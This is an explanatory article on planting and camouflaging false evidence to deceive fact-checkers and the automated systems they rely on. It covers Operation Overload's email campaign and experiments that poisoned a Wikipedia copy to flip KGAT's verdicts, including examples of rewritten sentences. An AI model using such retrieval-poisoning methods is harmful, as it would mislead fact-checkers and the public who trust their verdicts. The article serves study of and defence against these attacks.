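# Spear disinformation and the deception of fact-checkers who rely on evidence from automated systems

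## What spear disinformation is and how machine-assisted fact-checking works

Spear disinformation is deliberately false material aimed at a chosen claim, person or organisation. The name follows spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes an email for one recipient instead of sending the same message to millions. Fact-checkers are obvious targets because they compare public claims with evidence and publish the result, and so is the software that helps them find evidence. Someone can send a false document to the newsroom or put it where the newsroom's software will search.

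A small edit to Wikipedia can mislead a fact-checker who relies on an automated tool. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking software, mentions several real cases of tampering, including one in which someone changed Wikipedia's description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". Suppose a fact-checker finds the same claim in an advertisement and enters it into a tool that searches Wikipedia. The tool finds the altered sentence, reports that the evidence supports the claim, and displays the sentence under the verdict. The fact-checker reads the sentence and sees that it does support the claim, because someone edited it to do so. The tool doesn't have to malfunction for this to happen, since it found a relevant passage and interpreted it correctly.

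The term "spear disinformation" is rare. Abdelnabi and Fritz use it in passing for planted evidence that deceives the "humans in the loop", the people who read a system's output and decide what to do about it. They cite a magazine column, *Disinformation and Reflections From Usable Security* (2022), by Mary Ellen Zurko, who works on usable security, the study of how people's ordinary behaviour affects whether technical protections work. According to an MIT Lincoln Laboratory profile of Zurko, the column compares cyberattackers, who use people to subvert technical systems, with disinformation campaigns, which use technology to subvert people. Planted evidence does some of both, since it goes through the software to deceive the person reading the output. Most researchers use other terms for the same thing, such as evidence manipulation or the poisoning of an evidence base (the collection a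 system searches, for example Wikipedia, a news archive or the open web).

Unlike mass disinformation, which needs a large audience, spear disinformation can succeed by deceiving one reader. A web page that almost nobody visits may be enough if it comes up when the targeted person checks the relevant claim. The two often go together, as when a campaign pushes a false claim to the public and separately prepares the page that will appear to confirm it.

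It is harder for an outsider to tell spear disinformation from honest error. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) defines disinformation as "non-accidentally misleading information that is likely to create false beliefs". The word "non-accidentally" excludes a volunteer editor who misreads a medical journal. But readers can't see intent in a sentence, and an honest mistake in the same Wikipedia article would have produced the same verdict. Intent matters more once the false sentence has been corrected, because an honest editor will probably accept the correction, whereas a saboteur has a reason to restore the sentence or put it somewhere else.

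Abdelnabi and Fritz divide the manipulation of evidence into planting and camouflaging. Planting adds or rewrites evidence to support a false claim, as in the medical edit. Camouflaging alters relevant evidence so that a system no longer finds it or can no longer use it to decide whether the claim is true. Their real examples include people deleting political scandals from Wikipedia pages. Because a camouflaged passage can be entirely true, it is a borderline case under the definition, and Abdelnabi and Fritz use the term "spear disinformation" only for planting.

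### From a claim to a verdict

Fact-checkers had a usual sequence of work before any of it was automated. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps: pick out a statement to check, turn it into questions, gather evidence from relevant sources, and reach a verdict. Software can take over any of these steps, and products vary in which ones they handle.

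Fact-checkers first choose which claims to check, weighing the harm a claim might do against the effort of checking it. They cannot check some claims because many governments do not publish the relevant statistics. Software helps by transcribing broadcasts, marking the sentences that contain something checkable and ranking them. It can also compare each claim with earlier fact checks, since false claims tend to come back in new wording. Speed is a large part of the software's appeal. Nakov and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of the spread of some viral claims happens within ten minutes of the first post.

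If no earlier fact check covers the advertisement's claim about the procedure, the system has to find evidence, a step known as retrieval. Much of the research on retrieval uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and Verification), a collection of over 185,000 labeled claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. A FEVER system first picks out the Wikipedia pages that seem relevant and then ranks the sentences on those pages. The simplest method, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a passage and the fewer documents contain it, so the procedure's name gets a high weight and "the" gets almost none. Newer systems use neural networks trained on examples to tell useful evidence from random sentences.

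Few sentences pass this step, which matters for an attacker. KGAT, one of the systems that Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked, passes on only the five highest-ranked sentences, so the rest of Wikipedia has no influence on the verdict. An AI assistant with web search works similarly, but with a much larger collection. It sends out a query, reads a handful of results and writes an answer with links. In both cases the ranking favors relevance to the claim, and a sentence written to confirm a claim will usually be very relevant to it.

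A second model then compares the claim with the selected sentences and chooses one of three labels:

- *Supported*: the sentences, taken as true, establish the claim.
- *Refuted*: the sentences, taken as true, contradict it.
- *Not enough information*: the sentences do neither.

People easily confuse the last two. If Wikipedia has nothing on how well researchers have studied the procedure, the claim may still be correct, and "refuted" would be a false alarm. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes a recent academic search tool with a built-in fact-checker. Its instructions state that missing evidence is not contradiction, and it labels claims as supported, partial, contradicted or missing. The "partial" label addresses a problem that Nakov and colleagues also raise, that many claims are partly correct, or correct but misleading without their context.

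All of these labels describe how a claim relates to some retrieved text. Concluding that a "supported" claim is true requires assuming that the text is accurate. As *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022) points out, research benchmarks were built on the assumption that the evidence base contained only valid, factual information. Systems in use have no such guarantee because they draw on current reporting, which may unknowingly repeat the same falsehood or carry material from a disinformation campaign.

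Planting evidence can turn a verdict of "refuted" or "not enough information" into "supported". Camouflaging evidence mostly pushes verdicts towards "not enough information", whether the claim is true or false. That verdict can help an attacker even though it looks harmless and a cautious system would give it for many ordinary claims. A false claim that isn't refuted can keep circulating, and a fact-checker with a long queue has good reason to move on to something the tool can settle.

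### Why systems show their evidence, and to whom

Fact-checkers have to defend their verdicts, so a verdict without evidence is of little use to them. The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles requires members to document and source their work so that others can replicate the findings, according to the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). A fact-checker cannot meet that standard by reporting that a classifier labelled a claim "refuted". Nakov and colleagues therefore consider systems that check a claim against a trusted source more useful to professionals than systems that predict from signals such as the claim's wording or the way a post spreads. They also think automated verdicts may be most valuable inside the newsroom, where a person sees the evidence, the reasoning and the conclusion before writing anything. An organisation that publishes a wrong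 fact check can lose the trust it depends on.

Inspectable evidence (the passages, links or quotations that a system displays) lets readers see at a glance when the tool has retrieved a sentence about a different procedure. It is much less useful for spotting a sentence that is on topic, clearly written and false. Abdelnabi and Fritz warn that manipulated evidence could then create a "false sense of security", particularly among end users. However, people do not accept everything a tool suggests. Participants who used the checker in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* accepted its corrections in roughly 29–36% of the cases where they activated it, although that figure does not show whether they rejected the right ones.

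The damage a bad verdict does depends on who reads it. A professional fact-checker decides which claims to take up and what to publish, usually with the support of an editor and a corrections policy. A social media moderator decides whether a post stays up and whether it carries a warning. Moderators may see only a summary of the evidence, and their decisions affect people who never see any of it. A reporter has to decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to repeat a claim or challenge the person making it. Nakov and colleagues say that finding an earlier fact check during a live event could let journalists challenge a politician immediately, but that in 2021 journalists did not consider automatic checking credible enough for that.

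Ordinary users also decide whether to believe a claim and pass it on, but they have no colleague to ask. Full Fact, the UK's main fact-checking charity, observed in its review of 2025 that X users now very commonly reply to doubtful posts with "@grok is this true?", a question to the platform's AI assistant. The answers can be badly wrong. In November 2025, both Grok and the AI overviews in Google Lens wrongly identified fake imagery as showing a real attack on a train at Huntingdon. When Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models about fake content and false claims, more than one repeated misinformation, even after the charity had written about the items. These cases show that an assistant's answer may not reflect a correction that is already online, though they don't show that anyone had planted evidence for the models to find.

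### How far the tools had spread by late 2026

Professional fact-checking is a small field. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checkers worldwide in mid-2026, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026). The International Fact-Checking Network received responses from 141 organisations in February 2026, about three quarters of its members. Of those that answered its question on team size, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025.

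These teams have taken up AI quickly. In the same survey, 53.3% said they had integrated AI tools into their work, and another 27.7% had tested tools without adopting them. The share using no AI fell from 20% to 5.1% in a year. The most common use, at 77.4%, was research and information gathering. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) also describes growing use of generative AI for verification.

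Those numbers do not measure the share of fact-checkers who rely on automated verdicts, because the survey did not list verdicts among the uses it offered, and "research" could cover anything from searching a transcript to asking a chatbot whether a claim is true. In the interviews that Nakov and colleagues summarised in 2021, most fact-checkers did not expect tools for automating the verdict to come into use in the foreseeable future. Five years later, with far better models available, 73% of the organisations in the survey expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years. The share expecting it to take the lead had fallen from 12.9% to 5.8%.

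The best-documented tools in the field also do not give verdicts. Full Fact sells software that splits news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media posts into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. It labels the types of claim they contain, discards predictions and other uncheckable statements, and matches the rest against existing fact checks. People then do the checking. This design limits the effect of planted evidence, because the software does not search the open web for proof. Planted evidence can still mislead the person who later researches the claim, perhaps with a general-purpose AI assistant.

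Full Fact claims on its product page that over 40 organisations across 30 countries use its tools daily, but its annual review lists 29 organisations in 14 countries during 2025. Lost funding probably explains part of the difference. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), more than 25 organisations in the Arab Fact-Checking Network used the tools in a pilot and then lost access in 2025, after Google cut its funding.

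Nyariki (2025) reported in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* that Full Fact had begun inviting American fact-checking desks to test its tools before the 2026 midterm elections, with subsidised licences and short training sessions. There is much less evidence of the results in the United States, and the announcement named no American newsroom that was already using the tools.

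AI has also changed what fact-checkers have to check. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), from October, put AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. Its editors suspected AI involvement in four published fact checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The quarter share and the monthly counts probably measure different things, because Full Fact published about 640 fact checks in 2025, so 27 would be half of an average month's output, and suspected involvement is a looser test than AI generation. Both also reflect what one British charity chose to investigate, which may differ a good deal from what was circulating.

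*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. It judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading and found that 46 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as financial loss or social unrest. People in the UK had seen the items tens of millions of times. These figures do not measure spear disinformation, because such a sample would be unlikely to include a passage written for one fact-checker's search results.

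## Campaigns that send false material to fact-checkers

The operators of the best-documented campaign against fact-checkers make fake news reports, post copies around the internet, and then email newsrooms to ask whether the reports are real. They do not tamper with fact-checkers' search results. The news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists who track bots, exposed part of the campaign in January 2024 and called it Matryoshka. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a nonprofit in London, later found the emails and named the whole campaign Operation Overload. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679. The campaign was still active in November 2026.

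### How a fake reaches a newsroom

*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) traces how fakes usually reach fact-checkers, using 221 emails passed on by 20 organisations and over 250 fake videos and images. A fake first appears on a cluster of Russian-language Telegram channels. Kremlin-aligned websites, including sites in the Pravda network, repeat it, and an anonymous account posts it on X. Within hours, a second account replies to journalists and fact-checkers with a link to that post. On 2 February 2024, for example, one account posted a fake film poster about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and attributed it to the German broadcaster DW. Another account then sent 128 replies aimed at over 140 organisations, including the Bosnian fact-checker Istinomjer.

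The emails to fact-checkers come last. Their senders pose as concerned citizens, nearly always use Gmail, and write subject lines such as "Please check". Most of the links in the emails lead to the earlier Telegram and X posts. A fact-checker who looks the story up before replying will already find it in several places, as they would with a rumour that was really spreading.

The operators mainly use short videos carrying the logos of real news outlets, photographs of street graffiti, fake Instagram stories and fake screenshots of news articles. CheckFirst uses the term "content amalgamation" for combining several of these to support one story. One post on X, for instance, contained a doctored photograph of graffiti and a fake article about it attributed to the French newspaper *Le Parisien*.

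*Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster, 2024) gives an example of how fast the operators can do this. An F-16 fighter jet donated by the United States crashed in Ukraine on 26 August 2024. A week later, newsrooms received a photograph of graffiti mocking the crash, along with Instagram stories that appeared to show Fox News, the *New York Post* and CNN covering the graffiti. The same people made the photograph and all three stories, though the stories looked like independent reports.

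The operators also added a false sign of authentication to some of the fakes: QR codes in the visual style of VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online. Anyone who scanned one eventually arrived at VIGINUM's real website. Atanasova and her co-authors couldn't explain why, but they note that whoever controls such a code can change its destination at any time.

Many of the fakes are easy to expose. One video with the logo of the German outlet BR24 claims that a Ukrainian refugee stole tropical fish from the Berlin Aquarium and ate them, but a reverse image search traced his photograph to a Russian dating site. The photographs of graffiti are harder to expose. Hannes Mareen, an image forensics researcher at Ghent University, ran 53 of them through software that looks for traces of editing. It found signs of forgery in 42, though the signs were weak in ten of those.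 The other 11 may also be forged, because social media platforms compress images, which erases many of the traces.

### What the figures count

Figures for the campaign's size measure different things. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), the web summary of the first report, opens with the figure of more than 800 organisations "flooded with emails and social media mentions". In the report itself, the 800 are organisations that the operators had contacted on X. They include over 200 accounts of fact-checking organisations, but also companies and bystanders whom X tagged automatically because the original post had mentioned them. CheckFirst counted nearly 2,400 such posts. Only 20 organisations supplied the emails in the report.

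The September 2024 update put the number of emails far higher, at an estimated 71,000 since January. The researchers had obtained a contact list of 245 addresses that the operators used. They multiplied 245 by the number of emails CheckFirst itself had received, which must have been about 290. The result is right only if every address received every message. A footnote explains the method, but CheckFirst's web summary left it out and gave 71,000 as the number of emails sent.

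Something similar seems to have happened the following year. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which summarises a third report from June 2025, gives totals of over 700 emails recorded by the researchers and nearly 600 pieces of fake content since September 2024, with over 180 people and institutions impersonated. Gilbert's WIRED article about the same report, *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, attributes to the researchers a figure of up to 170,000 emails sent to more than 240 recipients. The larger figure is probably again the number of emails multiplied by the number of addresses, since 700 times 245 is 171,500.

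There is firmer evidence that the operators were producing more content. According to Gilbert, the researchers identified 230 pieces from July 2023 to June 2024, and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025. They attributed the increase to free AI tools, though better monitoring may explain some of it. In one video from February 2025, Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, appeared to encourage Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD. The footage came from a university video about a prize she had won, and the operators had cloned her voice.

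### Deceiving the checker, using up time, or getting a debunk

Researchers attribute at least three aims to the operators, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The simplest would be to deceive the fact-checkers, though asking professional verifiers to check the material is an odd way to do that, and many of the stories are absurd. In one video with the Al Jazeera logo, a Ukrainian refugee sets fire to a DNA testing centre because his results show that he is only 8% Ukrainian. A few videos still show the watermark of a free editing program.

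The graffiti do suggest that someone wanted to be believed, at least by the public. One carries the signature of LEKTO, a real French street artist with ties to conspiracy theorists, which would make it more plausible to a French viewer. Atanasova and colleagues also list a subtler goal of the campaign that they call "credibility baiting", but they report no case in which it worked. The operators hope for a mixed verdict such as "partially true", which they can then quote in support of the claim.

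None of these researchers reports that a fact-checker declared one of the fakes genuine, but some fact-checkers were briefly wrong about who was writing to them. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian fact-checking organisation Faktograf told SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in southeast Europe, that the team took the first few emails for legitimate inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups began to appear (*Operation Overload in SEE*).

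The evidence that the campaign used up fact-checkers' time is better, although no one seems to have measured how much. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organisations about a sample of about 50 fakes, or roughly five per fake. Some fakes had dozens. The researchers considered this duplication a worrying use of scarce resources, and most fact-checking teams are small. But the operators' emails did not prompt all of that work. Ukrainian and other Eastern European organisations wrote many of the debunks, and they have reason to follow false stories on Russian-language channels whether or not anyone emails them.

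Debunk.org's *Operation “Overload”* is a rare account by one of the targets. The Lithuanian organisation analysed 120 emails it had received and concluded that they had diverted resources from work on real disinformation. It dates the first inquiries to June 2023, so it received about two a week until the end of June 2024, and never more than four in a day. The emails contained 362 links to Telegram, about three per email, and checking those takes longer than deleting the email. But a team could ignore that volume fairly easily once it recognised the pattern.

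The third aim is to get a debunk published, because a debunk repeats the claim to people who would never otherwise have seen it. In February 2024 a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the senders with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted CORRECTIV's work and asked whether it could reach "as many people as possible". Atanasova and colleagues consider this proof that the operators want coverage even when it is negative. The reply does suggest this, but someone posing as a worried citizen might have written the same thing to stay in character.

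Stronger evidence came in October 2026 from a related operation, Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign best known for cloning the websites of Western newspapers. Operation Overload, by contrast, mostly keeps its audience on social media. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider, drew on hacked correspondence between the Russian presidential administration and the agency that ran Doppelgänger, which English-language reports usually call the Social Design Agency. The agency's staff kept a folder for the administration of publications about their work. It contained both people's reposts of a false story about a yacht belonging to Zelenskyy and debunks of it.

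The folder suggests that a debunk could help the operators even if it persuaded nobody of the false claim, since they could show it to their client as proof of activity. The folder doesn't show that debunks spread belief in the claims. Atanasova and colleagues raise that danger by citing the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find repeated statements more believable, but they did not test readers of the debunks. CheckFirst nonetheless wrote in June 2024 that the campaign had "achieved its goals in its first months", because over 250 articles had mentioned the fakes. By that standard, almost any response from a fact-checker counts as a success for the operators, even if it leaves every reader correctly informed.

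### Alarm about the campaign and evidence of its effect

CheckFirst has described the campaign in increasingly urgent terms. The notice for CheckFirst's *Webinar “Operation Overload”* says that the campaign "has hit record numbers on all metrics", but the metrics it lists (content creation, impersonation and the number of targets) all measure what the operators did. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, looked at the public response to the campaign and found very little.

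Oremus and Jiménez (2025), in *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*, reported ISD's finding that 134 of 135 posts in the first quarter of 2025 got most of their likes and shares from bots. The exception was a video with the logo of the television channel E! News, which falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid Hollywood actors to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk reposted it to 220 million followers, and it passed four million views. ISD's Joseph Bodnar argues that one success in a hundred is enough for the operators, which is plausible given how little each video costs. But fact-checkers had little to do with this success. According to Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, the operators had first passed the video to pro-Russian influencers with real followers.

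The campaign did worse in the next quarter. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covered roughly 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the first quarter, and the other two platforms had removed over 90%. ISD found no substantial engagement from real users with the remaining posts, and recommended writing about the campaign only when something notable changes.

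The two groups' TikTok findings seem contradictory at first. Gilbert reports that 13 accounts got three million views before the platform demoted them. ISD found that some of the campaign's TikTok accounts had more likes than views, usually a sign of artificial engagement, so three million views may represent far fewer people. But TikTok may really have shown the videos widely for a few days before demoting the accounts.

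ISD's findings are about the public, exclude Telegram and don't measure how the emails affected newsrooms. SEE Check's account, from around early 2025, covers the effect on newsrooms. The fact-checkers in it say the emails affected them less over time. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro regretted "every wasted minute", although the emails never disrupted the newsroom's work as a whole. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje in Serbia called them "a pretty stereotypical bot job". Fact-checkers had warned one another, learned to recognise the messages and stopped answering them.

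That is the experience of three specialist organisations in a well-connected network. Ilić was more concerned about other newsrooms that might not realise what they were dealing with. There is some reason for this concern, because the contact list included large news companies and regional French newspapers as well as fact-checkers, and 89% of the addresses were general inboxes, where the person reading may never have heard of the campaign. No one has published comparable interviews with those recipients. For the specialists, the evidence suggests that the campaign was a nuisance that faded once they knew about it, and that it fell well short of overloading them, despite its name.

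### The 2026 elections

Exposure has not stopped the operators. Between 30 June and 28 August, *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer and Smirnova, 2026), written for the German research organisation CeMAS, documented 141 different videos about that autumn's state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin and local elections in Lower Saxony. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption, fraud or addiction. The politicians belonged to the CDU, the SPD, the Greens, the Left and the FDP, and none belonged to the AfD, which the cloned Bourdon had told Germans to vote for.

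These are state and local politicians, many of them little known outside their regions. Accusations against them are harder to check than a story about Emmanuel Macron because reliable coverage of them is scarcer. The fakes still followed the established pattern of short videos on X carrying the logos of well-known media. Germany's domestic intelligence agency issued a warning in August, and several news organisations covered the campaign using data from Antibot4Navalny.

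The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) described the next campaign, which spread fakes before Spain's vote on 29 November. A video in the style of *El País* blamed Spain's housing crisis on sanctions against Russia and support for Ukraine. Another, supposedly by AFP, claimed without a source that 71% of Europeans did not believe elections could improve their economic situation. A fake front page of the French newspaper *La Croix* then carried the headline "Elections Will Change Nothing", so the invented statistic and the fake front page supported each other. Other videos falsely attributed statements to real economists, one of whom appeared to call for Catalan independence. The Insider does not say how many Spanish voters saw the fakes. Euronews' *Matryoshka* (2026), from the week of the election, noted that France, Italy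 and Poland would also vote in the coming months.

Researchers still do not know for certain who runs Operation Overload. The 2024 update found that someone had logged in to one of the sending accounts from a residential Russian internet address while emails were going out, and it traced the QR codes to a person connected with a Russian marketing agency. Meyer and Smirnova cite earlier reports that presume a link to the Social Design Agency because Overload and Doppelgänger share tactics and distribution networks. A leaked presentation also names one of Overload's Telegram channels. The Insider adds that the agency's documents included instructions for fake video reports in the name of Western media as early as 2022. One proposed video would pose as a trailer for a forthcoming story in the newspaper *Die Zeit* about an invented crime by teenagers from Ukraine in Germany. This evidence is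 consistent with a common operator, but a second team could have copied the method.

Lyndell concludes that the Doppelgänger team has had "more failures than successes". The yacht story was one of the successes. The Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published it in late 2023, and it appeared in English on DC Weekly, a fake news site whose founder lives in Russia. Within weeks, the Republican senators JD Vance and Thom Tillis had brought it up, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had reposted it. As with the USAID video, public figures who already held the view the story supported spread it to a large audience.

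### Earlier campaigns and the people they fooled

Some older and smaller campaigns did better against journalists. *Burned After Reading* (Lim, Maynier and colleagues, 2019) describes one that the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab named Endless Mayfly. The operators, whom the researchers linked to Iran with moderate confidence, published fake articles on copies of well-known news sites whose web addresses differed from the real ones by a letter or so. They then used fake Twitter accounts to send the links to journalists and activists. Once a story had spread, they deleted the article and redirected the link to the real news site, so anyone who checked it later found a genuine publisher but no article.

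Endless Mayfly is the clearest case here of professional journalists being fooled. In July 2017 Reuters reported that six Arab countries had asked FIFA, football's governing body, to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. The source was a counterfeit page of The Local, a real news site, and Reuters had to withdraw the story. A phone call to The Local would have exposed the fake, but the page looked authentic and the claim was plausible because several of those countries had cut ties with Qatar the month before.

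Another Citizen Lab report, *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2017), describes forgery inside genuine material. Hackers stole documents from David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia, and a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut published them with alterations. The original was a report on a project at the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty. The altered version made it look as if Satter was paying a much wider circle of Russian journalists and activists, including the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, for articles critical of the government. Citizen Lab could identify the changes because Satter still had the original. A fact-checker without it would have found that most of the document was authentic. Russian state media presented the leak as evidence of a foreign plot, but that doesn't show that their journalists believed it.

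Krafft and Donovan (2020), in *Disinformation by Design*, studied how anonymous forum users identified the wrong man as the driver who attacked a crowd in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. The users assembled what the researchers call evidence collages, single image files that combine screenshots, photographs and notes in support of a claim. Other people on the forum objected, but the image spread to other platforms without their objections, and readers there saw only the supporting evidence. The right-wing site GotNews published the wrong name as fact. Content amalgamation also gives the impression of abundant evidence, but Overload's operators fabricate each piece, whereas the forum users mostly collected real information and drew a false conclusion from it.

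Other operators imitate fact-checkers. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes War on Fakes, a website and Telegram channel that appeared the day before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It copies the look and language of a Western fact-checking organisation and publishes Russian propaganda, which state media and official accounts then promote. A Russian state-controlled outlet runs a similar site called FakeCheck. Russia has also set up its own international alliance of fact-checkers, modelled on the procedures of the International Fact-Checking Network. Someone searching for a fact check of a claim about the war could find a counterfeit one, with a verdict and what looks like a method. *Facing the Truth* does not report a newsroom mistaking a counterfeit for a real fact check.

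## Planting and hiding evidence in the sources a system searches

Operation Overload's operators bring their fakes to fact-checkers' attention. An attacker could instead change the sources that fact-checkers' software searches. Two studies from 2022 tested how well this works by tampering with a copy of Wikipedia and running fact-checking systems on it before and after. Earlier researchers who attacked such systems had mostly reworded the claims rather than changing the evidence. The systems in both studies are long out of date, so the exact figures now matter less than which kinds of tampering worked.

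### Two experiments on a copy of Wikipedia

Yibing Du, Antoine Bosselut and Christopher Manning wrote the earlier study, *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. They focused on claims from FEVER whose correct label was "refuted" or "not enough information". They used Grover, a language model trained on news articles, to generate ten fake articles about each claim, and added these to the articles the systems could search. In a second experiment, they instead inserted a paraphrase of each claim into genuine articles. In both experiments, they were trying to make the systems label the claim "supported".

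Abdelnabi and Fritz used the same collection but tried a wider range of attacks, including camouflaging, which Du and colleagues had not covered. They classify attacks by the attacker's goal (planting or camouflaging), constraints, available software, and knowledge of the target system. The constraints include whether the attacker can replace an existing sentence or only add a new one, and how much of the original they must keep to avoid notice. The attacker's knowledge mattered little, since several attacks worked nearly as well when the attacker had a different retrieval model from the target's, or only a tenth of the training data.

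The attackers in this second study could change or add at most five sentences per claim, and the planting attacks added only two. That can be enough because KGAT, the main system in the study, considers only five sentences.

### What a person would see

One of the claims was that the real name of Murda Beatz, a music producer, is Marshall Mathers, which is the rapper Eminem's real name. A sentence in Wikipedia refutes this by introducing Murda Beatz as Shane Lee Lindstrom, a Canadian producer from Fort Erie. The camouflaged version reads: "Murda Beatz is a hip hop record producer from Fort Erie, Ontario." This is true, but it omits his real name, so it no longer refutes the claim.

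A person who inspected this evidence would see an accurate sentence about the right man and a verdict of "not enough information" that follows from it. They would have to open the article's edit history to discover that someone had removed the name. They could also refute the claim by looking up the producer elsewhere, if they had a reason to keep looking.

Planting leaves false text that a checker could find. Another claim was that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Wikipedia describes it as a Spanish-language network that Comcast owns through NBCUniversal. In the rewritten sentence, Telemundo is "an English language television network", and most of the ownership details remain. Someone inspecting it would see a fluent sentence that supports the claim almost word for word. Confirming that Comcast owns Telemundo would make the sentence look more reliable.

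In the main planting experiments, however, the original sentence stayed in the collection alongside the false one. If the system retrieved both, a careful reader could see that Telemundo was described as Spanish-language in one and English-language in the other.

The attacks didn't always produce good forgeries. In a sentence planted to support the claim that Charles Manson was innocent, he was "proven innocent of all crimes of which he was acquitted". One camouflaging method sometimes broke a sentence with stray punctuation. Another changed characters in ways that readers can't see but that cause the software to misread the words. A person shown a sentence altered this way would find the right fact next to an inconclusive verdict, and would probably conclude that the tool had failed. The Murda Beatz paraphrase is less obvious because the verdict and the sentence agree.

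### How far accuracy fell

The table gives the share of claims that KGAT judged correctly in Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiments. "Supported" and "refuted" are the correct labels according to the unaltered Wikipedia.

| Change to the evidence | Supported claims | Refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Planting: false rewritten sentences added beside the originals | not tested | 38.4% |
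| Camouflaging: a true paraphrase replaces the original | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Camouflaging: character changes that readers cannot see | 39.6% | 50.3% |
| Camouflaging: a new sentence without the relevant fact replaces the original | 29.9% | 46.8% |

KGAT got more than a quarter of the refuted claims wrong even without an attack. Planting evidence lowered its accuracy on these claims to 38.4%, and almost all the verdicts that changed became "supported". Adding just one sentence lowered accuracy to 44%.

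The paraphrases that preserved the facts cut accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 51.0%. About 84% of the changed verdicts became "not enough information". This only partly helps someone trying to discredit a true claim, since the system stops confirming the claim but usually doesn't label it false.

A saboteur cannot know exactly how a fact-checker will word a claim, so Abdelnabi and Fritz also reworded the claims after preparing the false evidence. The rewording made little difference to the planting attack. On the refuted claims in this test, KGAT's accuracy under attack was 40.5% with the original wording and 39.1% with the new wording.

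Du and colleagues had found similar drops in accuracy. KGAT's accuracy on refuted and unverifiable claims together fell from 70.8% to 29.0% when Grover's articles were available, and to 34.1% when only one planted sentence got through. Accuracy fell most on the unverifiable claims, from 69.0% to 15.6%. Wikipedia has nothing that settles these claims, so there was no real evidence to counter the fake evidence. Du and colleagues link this to data voids, which are search topics with so little reliable material that whoever publishes first fills the results. The little-known German politicians in Operation Overload's videos are vulnerable for much the same reason.

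Planted sentences take up some of the five places, so accuracy might have fallen only because they pushed out useful evidence. To test this, Du and colleagues put random Wikipedia sentences in those places instead. KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims then fell by less than 7 percentage points, compared with 30 for the planted sentences. On unverifiable claims it fell by about 8 points instead of 53. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the content of the planted sentences.

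Their comparison with human writing is weaker. When they added 74 million online news documents instead of Grover's articles, KGAT's accuracy fell only to 67.1%. They conclude that synthetic disinformation deceives these systems more effectively than false content written by people. But they chose the news articles for containing words from the claims, whether or not the articles said anything false, while Grover wrote each of its articles for a particular claim. The result shows that targeted text does more harm than a huge amount of loosely related text, but not that a person writing for the same purpose would do worse than Grover.

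Systems also differed in how well they resisted the attack. The accuracy of one, called MLA, fell from 78.7% to 71.8% on refuted claims, although it did badly on unverifiable ones. To find out why, Du and colleagues swapped its retrieval step with KGAT's. KGAT's accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 50% with MLA's retrieval, and MLA's fell from 72% to 23% with KGAT's. MLA's retrieval let through fewer planted sentences, which probably explains part of this. The researchers also suspected that each verdict model was fitted too closely to the kind of sentences its own retrieval step supplied.

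### Adding evidence and replacing it

Planting worked almost as well when the original evidence was still there. In a simpler version of the Telemundo attack, KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims was 49.2% when Abdelnabi and Fritz replaced the original with the false sentence and 51.2% when they kept both. Camouflaging had almost no effect unless the original was removed. Accuracy on supported claims fell to 51.0% when true paraphrases replaced the original sentences, but it was 88.8%, almost exactly the normal level, when the originals remained.

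A camouflaged sentence provides no evidence for the claim, so it works only if the system can't find the fact elsewhere. If the sentence with Lindstrom's name is still in the collection, the system ranks it highly because it is the more relevant of the two, and still refutes the claim. A planted sentence, by contrast, supports the claim itself, and the system nearly always finds it because it closely resembles the claim. KGAT retrieved about 95% of the planted rewrites.

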